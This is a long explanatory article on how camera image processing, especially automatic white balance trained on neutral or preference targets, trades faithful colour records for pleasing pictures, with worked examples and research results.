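# Cameras and Sensing Systems That Favour Pleasing Pictures over Faithful Records

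## How a camera turns light into a picture, and what "faithful" can mean

A digital camera's sensor measures light at several million points. A chain of hardware and software steps, called the image signal processor (ISP), then computes a picture from those measurements. Engineers design some of these steps to recover what the sensor didn't measure, and they tune many of them to what people like to look at. The two aims seldom conflict in a holiday snapshot, but they can conflict badly when someone wants the picture as a record, for example of the colour of a sky or the number on a distant licence plate.

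The two kinds of processing that matter most here are automatic white balance and detail enhancement. Automatic white balance rescales the red, green and blue values to compensate for the colour of the light falling on a scene. Detail enhancement, increasingly done by machine-learned models, makes the picture sharper than the lens delivered. Both are steps in a longer sequence, and they are easiest to understand by following one exposure through it.

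### From raw image to finished picture

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, tiny devices that turn light into electric charge. A photodiode responds to the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover each one with a red, green or blue filter, usually in a mosaic that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. The numbers from this grid are the raw image. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) explains that they are linear, so twice the light gives twice the number. The raw image is the closest thing in a camera to a plain measurement, but the image signal processor (ISP) still subtracts the small positive value that the sensor produces in total darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the corners, where less light falls.

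Each pixel now has one colour value and needs three. Demosaicing computes the missing two from the pixels around it, so 24 million of the 36 million values in a twelve-megapixel photograph are computed. In *Mobile Computational Photography*, a survey written mostly at Google, Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) joke that consumers might be shocked to learn that "2/3 of their image is made up". "Made up" is a little harsh, since the estimates come from real measurements at neighbouring pixels. The software gives more weight to neighbours that resemble the pixel, which keeps colours from bleeding across an edge. Demosaicing goes wrong mainly where the scene contains detail as fine as the mosaic. The tight weave of a jacket, for example, can come out with coloured bands that the cloth never had.

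Pictures also contain noise because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average will vary by about 10, or 10%, from one exposure to the next, while a pixel that collects 10,000 will vary by about 100, or 1%. Phone pictures tend to be noisier because phones have small apertures, which admit roughly a hundredth of the light that a typical large camera takes in.

One remedy is to collect more light by taking several pictures. HDR+, which Google built into its Nexus and Pixel phones, aligns and merges two to eight frames, tile by tile. Where a tile differs from the reference frame by far more than noise would explain, perhaps because somebody moved a hand, the merge uses only the reference frame. Each extra frame is another measurement of the scene, so averaging *n* frames of a motionless scene divides the noise by the square root of *n*, and eight frames cut it to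 about a third.

The other way to reduce noise uses a single image. A filter finds similar patches and averages them, assuming their differences are noise. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), current filters preserve edges or rely on patterns learned from past images. But a filter can't always distinguish faint texture from noise, so heavy denoising smooths away pores and grass along with the speckle. The right strength is partly a matter of taste, and Delbracio and colleagues point out that ISPs often let camera makers tune it.

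White balance comes next in most accounts, though the order varies between manufacturers. The software estimates the colour of the light falling on the scene, called the illuminant, and divides each colour channel by it. The division is trivial, but the estimate is a difficult inference, usually made from the image alone. *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (Zhao, Afifi and Brown, 2025), from Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, reports that manufacturers frequently bias the result away from neutral to please the eye or to keep up a brand's look.

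A further calculation converts the sensor's own red, green and blue into a standard colour space modelled on human vision. The conversion is approximate because the sensor's filters do not have the same sensitivities as the eye. Engineers call the image up to this point "scene-referred" because its numbers still represent light in the scene. The next step weakens that correspondence by using a lookup table to replace each colour with one that the manufacturer thinks looks better. Delbracio and colleagues describe groups of "golden eye" experts who tune these tables by hand. They add that makers may sell the same camera with different settings in different regions, often somewhat more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The same raw image can therefore produce different colours depending on where the camera was sold.

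Tone mapping compresses the brightness range. A raw value can have between 1,024 and 16,384 possible levels, while a finished one often has only 256, so some tones have to merge. Camera makers choose which ones, and they often favour extra contrast. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes that most modern ISPs also adapt the mapping to each part of the picture, so two spots with the same raw brightness may differ in the finished picture.

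The last two steps are sharpening and JPEG compression. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) describes sharpening as using either unsharp masking or deconvolution. Unsharp masking subtracts a blurred copy of the picture to isolate the edges, then adds them back more strongly, which can create a bright rim in the sky beside a dark roof. Deconvolution tries to reverse the blur and needs an assumption about what the blur was. JPEG compression rounds off the finest detail most coarsely, because viewers are least likely to notice the loss.

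### Priors

Much of this works only because the software combines the measurement with a *prior*, a set of assumptions about the image that precede the measurement and are usually learned from past images.

People use priors all the time. If one item on a smudged shopping list reads "–ilk", almost anyone will buy milk, because milk is the usual item. This is a sensible way to read the list and may be right for years, but it will be wrong when the list belongs to a dressmaker who wanted silk, and the wrong reading will feel no different from the right ones.

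Demosaicing assumes that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and denoising assumes that texture repeats. White balance needs an assumption about the light, because the raw numbers alone cannot separate an object's colour from the colour of the light on it. *The color of fruits in photographs and still life paintings* describes the same ambiguity in human vision. Natural light ranges from blue to yellow, so a bluish tint could belong to the object or the light. The paper also raises the possibility that faces help, because their colour is so familiar that it could reveal what light is falling on them.

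A prior affects the picture most where the measurement is weakest. It matters little in bright sun with no zoom, but in the dark or at the far end of the zoom, it may supply most of what the viewer sees.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Consider a white shirt at sunset. As a simplification, the raw value in each channel is the strength of the light multiplied by the share of it that the shirt reflects. Let the sunset have strengths of 1.0 in red, 0.6 in green and 0.3 in blue, and let the shirt reflect 90% of everything. The sensor then records 0.90, 0.54 and 0.27. (These figures are invented, but the proportions do no harm to the argument.)

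| The picture is faithful to | Red | Green | Blue | The shirt comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light that reached the camera | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.27 | orange |
| the colours of the objects, whatever the light | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | white |
| what a person standing there saw | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.49 | cream |

A photograph of a white shirt at sunset can be faithful to the light, which means keeping the proportions of the raw red, green and blue values, or faithful to the shirt, which means dividing out the sunset's colour so that the shirt looks white. Full white balance attempts the second, and it depends on knowing the sunset's colour. An orange shirt under white light at noon could produce the same three raw values, and the same correction would then turn it white.

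Human vision adjusts to coloured light, which is why a page still looks white under a yellow lamp, but the adjustment is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues give this as one reason why a fully neutral picture can look unnatural. The figures in the last row of the table are based on the assumption that the eye removes part of the tint (the square root of each strength), but a real observer might remove more or less. Showing that observer the unaltered light afterwards would not reproduce what they saw. Someone looking at a phone in a white-lit kitchen has not adapted to a sunset, so the orange shirt on the screen looks more orange than it did on the beach.

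*Your Phone Wasn't Built for the Apocalypse* (Bogost, 2020), an *Atlantic* essay about wildfire smoke on the American West Coast, describes how the novelist Robin Sloan photographed the orange sky in Oakland twice, once with a phone's automatic colour and once with an app that allows manual white balance. He judged that reality lay "about halfway between them". A third photograph, from a camera fixed to a daylight setting, looked much stranger to one man who had been there than the scene had in person. One witness is not much evidence, but the daylight setting does not correct for the unusual light, so the photograph that looked wrong to him should be nearer to the light itself.

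A manufacturer who leaves some warmth in a sunset might be serving the customer's taste or might be getting closer to what the customer saw, and the finished picture does not show which. Anyone who complains that a camera "prefers pretty pictures to true ones" therefore needs to specify what they mean by "true".

### Preferred colour before machine learning

All of this predates neural networks. In 1970, R. W. G. Hunt, a colour scientist who had been assistant director of research at Kodak in Harrow, published a paper on the objectives of colour reproduction. His textbook *The Reproduction of Colour*, first published in 1957, has a chapter on six of these objectives in its sixth edition (Hunt, 2004).

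Spectral reproduction copies how a surface reflects each wavelength, so that the copy matches the original under any lamp. Colorimetric reproduction matches measured colour and relative brightness, and exact reproduction also matches absolute brightness. Equivalent reproduction adjusts the measured values so that the picture, in its viewing conditions, looks the way the scene looked. Corresponding reproduction matches how the scene would have looked at the picture's own level of brightness, which is more practical because a print can't be as bright as a scene such as a beach. Preferred reproduction gives up the match to make the picture more pleasing. The first five are all kinds of accuracy. Spectral reproduction fits roughly in the table's row for objects, colorimetric and exact in the row for light, and equivalent and corresponding in the row for the observer.

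An early clue to what people find more pleasing came from an experiment on colour memory that C. J. Bartleson published in 1960. Fifty observers picked, from 931 standard colour chips, the ones that best matched their memory of ten familiar things. For all ten, the average choice differed from the measured colour. Observers remembered grass as greener and brick as redder than they were, and *Memory Color Effect Induced by Familiarity of Brand Logos* recounts that eight of the ten colours were more saturated in memory.

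In 1962, Bartleson and Bray found that people prefer the hues they remember for some objects but not for others. *Memory and preference for the colors of objects* (Siple and Springer, 1983) summarises their results. For Caucasian skin, people preferred the hue they remembered, which was yellower than real skin, but for blue sky and green grass they preferred hues closer to the real ones than to those they remembered.

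Siple and Springer then ran their own test with eighteen adults, six of them Xerox employees skilled in colour reproduction. Each person used an instrument to set the colour of a carrot, an orange, a lime and three other foods, first from memory, then as they would like it to be, and finally to match a photograph. The remembered and preferred colours were close to correct in hue and lightness but too saturated. On the Munsell scale, a standard system for ordering colours, the remembered colours were 1.84 steps more saturated than the match and the preferred ones 2.33 steps, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The experts exaggerated saturation as much as everybody else. Six foods and eighteen people are too few to establish a general rule about taste, but the preference for extra saturation agrees with what camera makers have found worth selling.

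Preferred colours are harder to establish for skin. *Colour and Tolerance of Preferred Skin Colours* (2010) reports that studies consistently find a difference between preferred and actual skin colours but identify different preferred colours. This may be partly because preferences vary with whose skin is shown. Siple and Springer cite a 1973 study in which viewers wanted more saturation in Caucasian skin and less in Japanese skin. In a doctoral thesis supported by Hewlett-Packard, Zeng nevertheless developed a procedure that detects skin in a photograph and shifts it towards a preferred colour, and applied the same approach to foliage and blue sky. More recently, *Image Quality Factors Influencing Selfie Preference* (2025) found that smartphones generally rendered skin brighter and more saturated than measured skin, and that skin colour influenced people's liking for a selfie more than any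 other factor. The trade has been open about the practice, and the International Color Consortium, which sets the standard for colour profiles, cautions that the values in a file may be a "preferred color rendering" of the original instead of a faithful one.

These experiments also show that the third kind of fidelity is hard to check. The obvious way to compare a picture with what a person saw is to ask them, but they answer from memory, which adds saturation. Photographs may also have helped form that memory. Lehmann (2016), in *Color Goes Electric*, argues that the photographic industry has shaped how people remember the world as well as how they picture it.

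### The argument that every photograph is constructed

Some writers conclude that the contrast between recording and pleasing is naive. Bogost argues that there are no unfiltered images, "just differently filtered ones". Film never recorded colour neutrally: Kodak Portra was designed for balanced skin tones, Fuji Velvia for vibrancy, and ordinary daylight film turned living rooms yellow. Digital sensors respond only to brightness, so software has to construct the colour. With manual white balance, the software still constructs the colour, but the photographer chooses the balance.

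Most of that is right, as the walk through the ISP showed. The point about sensors goes slightly too far, because although a photodiode cannot distinguish colours, the filter in front of it selects for them. When the red-filtered pixels collect three times as much light as the blue-filtered ones, that ratio measures something outside the camera. The larger problem is that even if every picture involves processing, it does not follow that we learn equally little from every picture, and Sloan had no trouble placing the two photographs on either side of what he had seen.

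Faithfulness is a matter of degree. A practical test is to change some aspect of the scene, keep the camera the same, and see whether the picture changes too. Velvia film is faithful enough for most purposes. It made all lawns too green, but a parched lawn still came out browner than a watered one, and someone who knew the film could allow for the exaggeration. Merging a burst of frames does better, because the picture then depends on more of the scene's light than a single frame does. A correction that pulls every complexion towards one preferred colour does worse, because it makes two people's complexions differ less in the photograph than in life. A zoom feature that adds detail the lens did not record is worse still if it would have added the same detail whatever was there.

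A single picture can also be faithful in some respects and not in others. When a phone renders an orange sky as grey, the picture may still show each building in its place, with the right number of windows, but the sky looks the same as it would on an overcast morning.

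## How automatic white balance estimates and removes the colour of light

Automatic white balance estimates the illuminant as three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue in the light. It then multiplies every pixel's red, green and blue values by factors, called gains, that would make that light look neutral. Researchers usually aim to make grey surfaces look grey, so in their work a faithful picture is one that is true to the colours of the objects.

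The scaling relies on the same simple model as the example of the white shirt at sunset, in which one light illuminates the whole scene. *Convolutional Color Constancy* (Barron, 2015) calls this model "a severe oversimplification" because it ignores shading and any change in the light from place to place. In a kitchen lit by a warm lamp and a window, one set of gains can correct for the lamp or the daylight, but not both, so the other will leave a tint.

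### The grey-world method

The simplest way to estimate the colour of the light from a picture is a rule that Buchsbaum published in 1980, now called grey-world. It assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, so any colour in the average must come from the light. Suppose the raw values in a picture average 0.60 in red, 0.30 in green and 0.10 in blue. Grey-world takes the light to have the same proportions. To make the three averages equal while leaving green unchanged, the camera multiplies red by 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 and blue by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3.

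| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw value | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average after correction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The example assumes a sensor that gives three equal values for white light, but real sensors are more sensitive to green. *Fast Fourier Color Constancy* (Barron and Tsai, 2016) describes this as a traditional design choice that lets the camera balance a picture by turning red and blue up, without pushing bright areas past the maximum. Turning a channel up also amplifies its noise, so a blue gain of 3 triples the noise in blue.

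Grey-world works fairly well on a busy street, where the colours of brick, leaves and paintwork roughly average to grey. It fails on a lawn, where the grass makes the average green. The correction then removes green from the whole picture, and a grey path across the lawn turns magenta.

Several other rules make different assumptions. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) explains that *white patch* treats the brightest patch in the scene as a perfect white reflector. *Grey edge* assumes that the colour differences across edges average to grey. *Shades of grey* combines grey-world and white patch in one formula, which raises every value to a power *p*, averages the results within each channel, and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1, this is grey-world. As *p* grows, the brightest pixels count for more, until only the maximum matters and the rule becomes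 white patch. All these rules need little computation and no training, but each fails when its assumption is wrong.

### Two scenes with the same averages

The averages in the example could have come from grey objects under an orange lamp or from orange wood panelling in white light.

| | Light (red, green, blue) | Average surface | Average raw value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey objects, orange lamp | 1.00, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
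| Orange wood, white light | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

Grey-world applies the same gains to both scenes. They are correct for the first, but in the second they turn the wood grey and make a small white saucer in front of it bright blue. A range of scenes between these two, with paler wood under yellower light, would give the same averages.

Researchers measure the size of such a mistake as an angle. They treat the estimated light and the true light as two arrows in a space whose axes are red, green and blue, and calculate the angle between them:

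angular error = arccos [ (**e** · **t**) ÷ (|**e**| × |**t**|) ]

**e** is the estimate, **t** is the true light, the dot means multiplying the matching channels and adding the results, and the bars mean a vector's length. For the wood in white light, **e** is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and **t** is (1, 1, 1). The numerator is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.00, and the lengths are √0.46 ≈ 0.678 and √3 ≈ 1.732. The ratio is therefore 0.851, which is the cosine of about 32 degrees. For the grey objects under the orange lamp, the same estimate has an error of zero.

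The measure compares only directions, as *Color Constancy in Hyperspectral Imaging via Reduced Spectral Spaces* (2026) notes, so an estimate with the right colour but the wrong brightness still gets a perfect score. If the light is white and the estimate has too much red and too little blue by the same amount, an error of 2 degrees would leave a white wall with about 9% more blue than red, which many people would not notice. At 9 degrees, the wall would have nearly 50% more blue than red and look plainly blue.

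A picture contains more information than its average red, green and blue values, and some of it can show whether a colour comes from the light or from the objects. For example, a glossy highlight on varnished wood mostly shows the colour of the lamp, not the wood. Without such clues, the camera can only rely on which lights and object colours are most common.

### Learning which light to expect

Learned estimators derive their assumptions about what is usual from photographs in which the colour of the light is known. The photographer places a chart with grey patches in each scene. A grey patch reflects red, green and blue equally, so its raw values give the proportions of these colours in the light. This measurement is the neutral target, and training adjusts the estimator until its estimates are close to the targets.

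Many of these systems take as input a histogram of colours, which counts how many pixels have each colour but does not record where they are in the picture. Barron's version describes each pixel by two numbers, the logarithm of green divided by red and the logarithm of green divided by blue. Coloured light multiplies every pixel's red, green and blue values by the same three factors. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, this shifts the whole histogram without changing its shape. To find how far it has shifted, the software tries every position, scores each with a filter it learned from the training photographs, and picks the one with the highest score.

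Barron trained the filter to tell well-balanced pictures from badly balanced ones, rather than to learn what typical colours look like. The trained filter gives higher scores to sky-like blues and lower scores to pale greens, which tend to appear when the balance is wrong. This approach cut errors on standard benchmarks by nearly 40%.

Barron and Tsai's successor, FFCC, added something closer to an explicit prior, a learned map that makes each possible illuminant more or less likely to be chosen, whatever the picture contains. The trained map roughly follows the colours of a glowing hot object, from orange to blue, a range that also includes most ordinary lamps and daylight. When Barron and Tsai removed this map and a companion map that adjusts how much the picture's evidence counts, the average error on a standard test set rose from 1.80 to 2.14 degrees. FFCC also outputs an estimate of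 its uncertainty, so in a video the software can use earlier frames to decide between, say, a blue wall in white light and a white wall in blue light. In 2016 it took 1.44 milliseconds per image on a Google Pixel XL, which was fast enough for everyday use.

The prior reduces the average error, but it fails on the wood panelling. In an invented example, a training set contains 100 pictures with exactly these colours and nothing else to tell them apart, of which 95 show grey objects under an orange lamp and 5 show orange wood in white light. Always estimating orange light is correct for 95 pictures and wrong by 32 degrees for 5, for an average error of 1.6 degrees. Always estimating white light gives an average error of 30 degrees, and an estimate halfway between gives 16. Training that minimises the average error will therefore produce an estimator that always chooses orange light, not a compromise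 between the two. Its average error of 1.6 degrees would be an excellent published result, even though everyone who photographed panelling by daylight would get grey wood.

A milder bias appears across whole datasets. *Learning Illuminant Estimation from Object Recognition* (2018) found that its estimator had implicitly learned to reproduce the average illuminant of its training set. Shifting all its estimates towards the true average illuminant of the test pictures would have cut its error from 4.84 to 4.60 degrees on one test set and from 4.32 to 4.23 degrees on another. The bias was small in these tests, but a user's camera cannot make this correction because nobody has measured the average illuminant of the pictures its user will take.

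These methods do not require a neutral target. As Barron and Tsai point out, the training data alone determine whether a system learns to estimate the true illuminant or an attractive one, and manufacturers can supply targets based on what viewers prefer.

### A model that uses the time of day

A phone's clock and location provide information about the light that is not in the picture. In *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, Afifi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an estimator built at Samsung that uses both. It has about 5,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while some rival networks have millions, and it runs in a quarter of a millisecond on a signal processor in the Samsung S24 Ultra.

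Clock time alone would be a poor guide, because seven in the evening can be broad daylight in June and dark in December. The software therefore uses the date and location to calculate when six solar events happen that day: dawn, sunrise, noon, sunset, dusk and midnight. For each event it computes

closeness = 1 − (seconds between the photograph and the event) ÷ 86,400

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A photograph taken half an hour before sunset has a closeness to sunset of about 0.98. If solar noon was six and a half hours earlier, its closeness to noon is about 0.73. The software takes the square root of each value and adds six markers for whether the photograph came before or after each event, since the light before sunset differs from the light after it. Because astronomy supplies the sun's timetable, the model doesn't have to learn it from photographs taken all over the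 world.

The sun's position has little effect on the light in a curtained room, so the model also receives the sensor's sensitivity setting (ISO), the shutter speed, whether the flash fired, and measurements of noise. A high ISO and a slow shutter suggest dim light, often indoors. One branch of the network condenses all this to 16 numbers. A second branch condenses two colour histograms, one of the picture and one of its edges, to another 16. A few more layers use the 32 numbers to estimate the light's ratios of red to green and blue to green.

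Existing datasets lacked times and locations, so Afifi and colleagues collected their own. They photographed each scene twice, once with a colour chart to get the neutral target and once without it, and used only the second picture for training and testing. The 3,224 images all come from the main camera of the S24 Ultra and cover sunrise, noon, sunset and night, several kinds of weather, and artificial light, including coloured LEDs. They trained the model on 2,619 images, used 205 to compare versions, and kept 400 for the final test.

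The table compares it on those 400 with two simple rules and two learned systems, FFCC and C5. C5, from *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* (2020), was designed to work on unfamiliar cameras, but the version here was trained only on Samsung's training pictures. All figures are angular errors in degrees against the neutral target.

| Method | Average | Median | Average of the worst 5% | Largest |
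|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-world | 6.23 | 6.01 | 18.05 | 28.09 |
| White patch | 4.01 | 2.92 | 14.01 | 34.22 |
| FFCC | 2.62 | 1.46 | 16.59 | 48.97 |
| C5 | 1.95 | 1.32 | 8.15 | 16.78 |
| Time-aware model | 1.84 | 1.24 | 9.17 | 35.42 |

The time-aware model has the lowest average error, less than a third of grey-world's. Its typical error of a little over one degree would be hard to see. But on its worst 5%, or 20 of the 400 pictures, its error averages 9 degrees, which is easy to see. Those 20 pictures contribute a quarter of its total error. FFCC is a more extreme case, because its average error is less than half of grey-world's, but its error on its worst 20 pictures is almost as large as grey-world's on its own worst 20.

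C5 does better than the time-aware model on the worst 5% of images because of one indoor scene, where the time-aware model misjudged the colour of the light by 35 degrees. Without each system's largest error, the other 19 errors in this group average 7.8 degrees for the time-aware model and 7.7 for C5. One photograph is little evidence for judging a system, though a camera's owner would remember such a large error.

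Afifi and colleagues tested four versions of the model, with and without two kinds of noise measurement. The version with both had the lowest average error, at 1.84 degrees compared with 1.93 for the version with neither. It also had the largest single error, at 35 degrees compared with 23.

### What the clock contributes

To find out which inputs mattered, Afifi and colleagues removed them in turn and measured the error on the 205 validation pictures. Colour histograms alone gave an average error of 2.03 degrees and the full set of inputs gave 1.66. Leaving out only the time of day raised the average to 1.89 and the error on the worst 5% from 6.95 to 9.41. The clock seems to help most with the hardest pictures, which makes sense, because those are the ones whose colours leave the most room for doubt. (The worst 5% of 205 is only about ten pictures.)

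The time of day is not much use by itself. On the 400 test pictures, a version that used only the time of day estimated the colour of the light with an error of 3.47 degrees outdoors and 9.39 degrees indoors, where the light depends on when people switch on the lamps.

A version that received everything except the colour histograms still had an average error of 2.29 degrees on the validation pictures, compared with 5.76 for grey-world. However, the noise measurements probably gave it some information about the scene's colours, because they include separate figures for red, green and blue, and a channel that collects more light has more noise. Another of the team's tests supports this explanation. On the same pictures, with areas lit by a second light source masked out, time alone gave an error of 5.28 degrees. Adding the ISO reduced it to 4.22, while adding the noise statistics instead reduced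 it to 2.34. Telling indoors from outdoors is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since the ISO helps with that too.

The time of day is therefore best treated as a prior that narrows the range of likely light colours before the method uses the colours in the image to choose among them. It helps as long as the light is normal for the hour. If wildfire smoke turned the sky orange at noon, the time and the image would suggest different estimates, and the published averages don't show which the method would follow.

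The model also depends on the camera it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues explain that two sensors give different raw values for the same object in the same light, so what an estimator learns on one can be wrong for another. Afifi and colleagues tested their model on 257 scenes from the telephoto camera of a later phone, the S25 Ultra. Its error averaged 2.06 degrees with no adjustment and 1.53 degrees after a calibration that converted the new camera's colours and settings to those of the old one. A known difference between sensors is therefore fairly easy to correct, but differences between scenes are harder because nobody can calibrate for a scene in advance.

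### Scenes unlike the training set

Standard tests tend to overstate the accuracy of learned estimators. *On Finding Gray Pixels* (2019) points out that when researchers split one dataset into training and test pictures, the two sets often share cameras and even scenes. A fairer test is to train on one dataset and test on another.

*RL-AWB* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on night photographs in which methods were trained on NCC, a set of 513 images from a single camera, and tested on LEVI, a set of 700 from an iPhone 16 Pro and a Sony camera. FFCC's average error was 7.1 degrees, and C5's was 11.7. The worst result came from GCC, a 2025 method in which an image generator paints a colour chart into the scene so that software can measure the light's colour from it. GCC averages 1.9 degrees on a standard set of well-lit pictures, but here it averaged 43. On the worst quarter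 of the images it was off by 90 degrees, the largest error the measure allows, which suggests that the method had failed completely. C4, an older learned network, averaged only 3.5 degrees.

The system that Lee and Chen's team proposed held up best, with an error of 3.2 degrees. It searches for pixels that are probably grey and estimates the light from those, while a small learned component adjusts two settings for each picture. The search for grey pixels seems to account for most of the result, since the same method without the learned component averaged 3.25 degrees. Its assumption about grey surfaces doesn't come from training data, so a change of dataset has little effect on its accuracy. On ordinary scenes, however, where the training pictures are a good guide, learned estimators are usually more accurate than such rules.

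Another way to deal with unusual scenes is to train on them. In August 2026 the same two lead authors published a system for pictures dominated by a single colour, such as close-ups, snowfields and concert stages, where the colour of the surface is hardest to distinguish from the colour of the light. Part of the system looks for bright, nearly colourless pixels, which are likely to be highlights. In *SAFE*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,271 such pictures. The average error was 6.78 degrees for grey-world and 1.94 for SAFE. On the worst quarter, the averages were 14.08 and 4.66.

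C4 reached 2.23 degrees when retrained on the same images, so most of that improvement came from the training pictures. The specialisation also made SAFE less accurate on the standard set of general scenes, where it averaged 2.23 degrees and C4 averaged 1.35. The ambiguity remains even though the average on single-colour scenes is low. The system has learned which combinations of surface and light are common in that collection, and its estimate for a red wall photographed under a light that the collection lacks would still be a guess.

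Some conditions have hardly any training pictures. *CHROMA-MILL* (2026), a November paper on dim scenes under coloured light, describes severe underexposure as almost unexplored and cites evidence that learned estimators are sensitive to changes in brightness alone. One response is to render the missing examples by computer, as *A General Pipeline for Dense Illuminant Estimation via Physically Based Synthetic Data* (2026) does. The colour of the light at every point in these scenes is known exactly because the software set it. Rendering can easily supply many training pictures of a room under green light, but only if someone has thought to include that colour.

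## Training white balance on what people prefer

A neutral target comes from a grey patch, so anyone with a colour chart can check it. A manufacturer can instead train the same estimator on a *preference target*, a label that records how somebody thought the picture should look. The camera still divides by the three numbers the estimator outputs, but those numbers are no longer an estimate of the light's colour.

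For the white shirt at sunset, the neutral target is the colour of the light, which is 1.0 in red, 0.6 in green and 0.3 in blue. For someone who prefers a cream shirt, the target has to be about 1.0, 0.77 and 0.55. Researchers call this second target a "preferred illuminant", although no light source on the beach had that colour, and they score estimates of it with the same angular error.

### How the photographer set the labels

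For their time-aware estimator, Afifi and colleagues collected 3,224 scenes, each with both kinds of label. An expert photographer took the pictures and later set the preference targets, on the reasoning that someone who had been there would know how each scene should look. The instructions were to make each picture look more natural, reflect what the photographer had observed, and look more attractive.

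The photographer worked on a screen, using software that could blend the neutral white balance from the colour chart with the phone's automatic setting, and then make the result warmer or cooler. On average, the finished labels lie 2.67 degrees from the neutral target and only 1.34 degrees from the phone's setting. The photographer may have agreed with Samsung's engineers about most scenes. But people who start from two suggestions tend to end up near one of them, so the distances alone cannot show whether the photographer agreed with the phone's setting or was influenced by it.

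### The test with twenty viewers

To check that other people liked the result, Afifi and colleagues showed 20 participants pairs of finished pictures on a calibrated monitor. One picture in each pair used the neutral label and the other used the photographer's. The participants also saw the time of day, such as "sunset", and chose the picture that looked more natural. Each judged 100 pairs, and overall they picked the photographer's version in 1,439 of 2,000 trials (71.95%).

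The 72% is a clear majority, but it applies only to the scenes where the choice of label matters most. The team ranked the scenes by how far apart the two labels were, then drew the 100 at random from those with the largest differences. This was a sensible way to run the test, since people can only guess when two pictures look the same, but the figure for an ordinary snapshot could be much closer to half.

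The wording of the question also affects the result, because "most natural" is a different criterion from "most attractive" or "most like what was there". Someone looking at a monitor can compare a picture of a lawn only with their idea of lawns in general, and people tend to remember grass as greener than it is. Telling viewers that a picture shows a sunset gives them useful context, but it also invites them to choose the version that looks more like a typical sunset. The study therefore partly measured viewers' expectations of how such scenes look.

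The participants also had only two options, and the phone's own white balance was not one of them, although the photographer's labels were closer to it than to neutral. Viewers might have liked the phone's version just as well, or wanted something warmer than either.

Finally, the overall percentage could have arisen in two ways. Nearly everybody may have preferred the photographer's version of some 72 scenes and the neutral version of the rest, in which case a manufacturer should learn which scenes need which treatment. Or, for each scene, about 14 people out of 20 may have preferred the photographer's version, in which case the manufacturer should give customers a setting to choose between the two.

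### Why a fully neutral picture can look wrong

Leaving some of the tint in a picture can reflect how people see as well as what they like. The eye usually removes only part of a tint, as in the sunset example, and vision scientists call this incomplete chromatic adaptation.

The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths. In Johannes von Kries's classic 1902 account, each type adapts separately by dividing its response by its response to the prevailing light. White balance does almost exactly the same to the three colour channels. If the division were complete, a white shirt would look white under any light.

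Several models therefore add a number *D*, the degree of adaptation, which is 1 when adaptation is complete. Shen and Fairchild (2023), in *Weighted Geometric Mean (WGM) method*, propose that each type of cone divides by

light^*D* × reference^(1 − *D*)

where the reference is the light that the eye stays adapted to when *D* is 0. The table applies this to the shirt. It takes white as the reference and lets the camera's three channels stand in for the cones, so the figures are only a rough guide.

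| Degree of adaptation | Red | Green | Blue | The shirt looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.27 | orange |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.49 | cream |
| 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.58 | paler cream |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | white |

A *D* of 0.5 is the same as taking the square root of each strength, as we assumed for the cream shirt in the first section. Shen and Fairchild found that a *D* of 0.64 best fitted an older experiment by Fairchild when they used a single value for all eight of its lights. When they fitted each light separately, *D* ranged from 0.52 to 1, so a camera that always left the same share of the tint would be wrong for many kinds of light.

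The best reference was also the blue of a clear sky rather than white. This agrees with *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, a study in which 16 observers adjusted a colour until it looked grey under various coloured lights. For almost every light, their average setting was closer to daylight blue than the light itself was.

Human vision only partly corrects for the colour of the light. Reeves (2025) observes in *The rosy-fingered dawn* that the surroundings look reddish at dawn even after the eye has had time to adapt. *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* draws on more than 60 laboratory measurements and puts typical human performance at about 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that objects keep their colours perfectly. The extreme case is the single-wavelength yellow light of low-pressure sodium lamps, under which coloured cards all take on the lamp's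 tint and differ only in lightness, according to *Paradoxical impact of memory on color appearance of faces*.

By contrast, Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, found close to perfect constancy when they asked people in an office, under five different lights, to identify the colour of a familiar object that was not in the room. They argue that laboratory tasks, whose results range from 15% to 80%, underestimate how well people do in ordinary life. The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because a person can see that the whole room is orange and still know which mug is white. The office experiment tested the ability to identify an object's colour, which is the skill people need most, but a photograph also has to convey how the room looked.

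If the picture is meant to show what an observer on the beach saw, making it fully neutral removes too much of the orange tint. The shirt comes out plain white, although it looked tinted to people there. Leaving in the part of the tint that the observer's eye did not remove would bring the picture closer to what the observer saw. This is the best argument for preference targets, but it justifies only that amount of orange, and people may like more.

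Researchers can try to predict how far chromatic adaptation falls short without asking anyone what they like. Tominaga, Horiuchi and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction of Incomplete Chromatic Adaptation Under Illuminant A from Images*, did this for paintings under incandescent light and found that three image features were enough for the estimate. Such a target would be harder to produce than a photographer's label, and the S24 dataset does not include one.

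### Lower errors on the preference target

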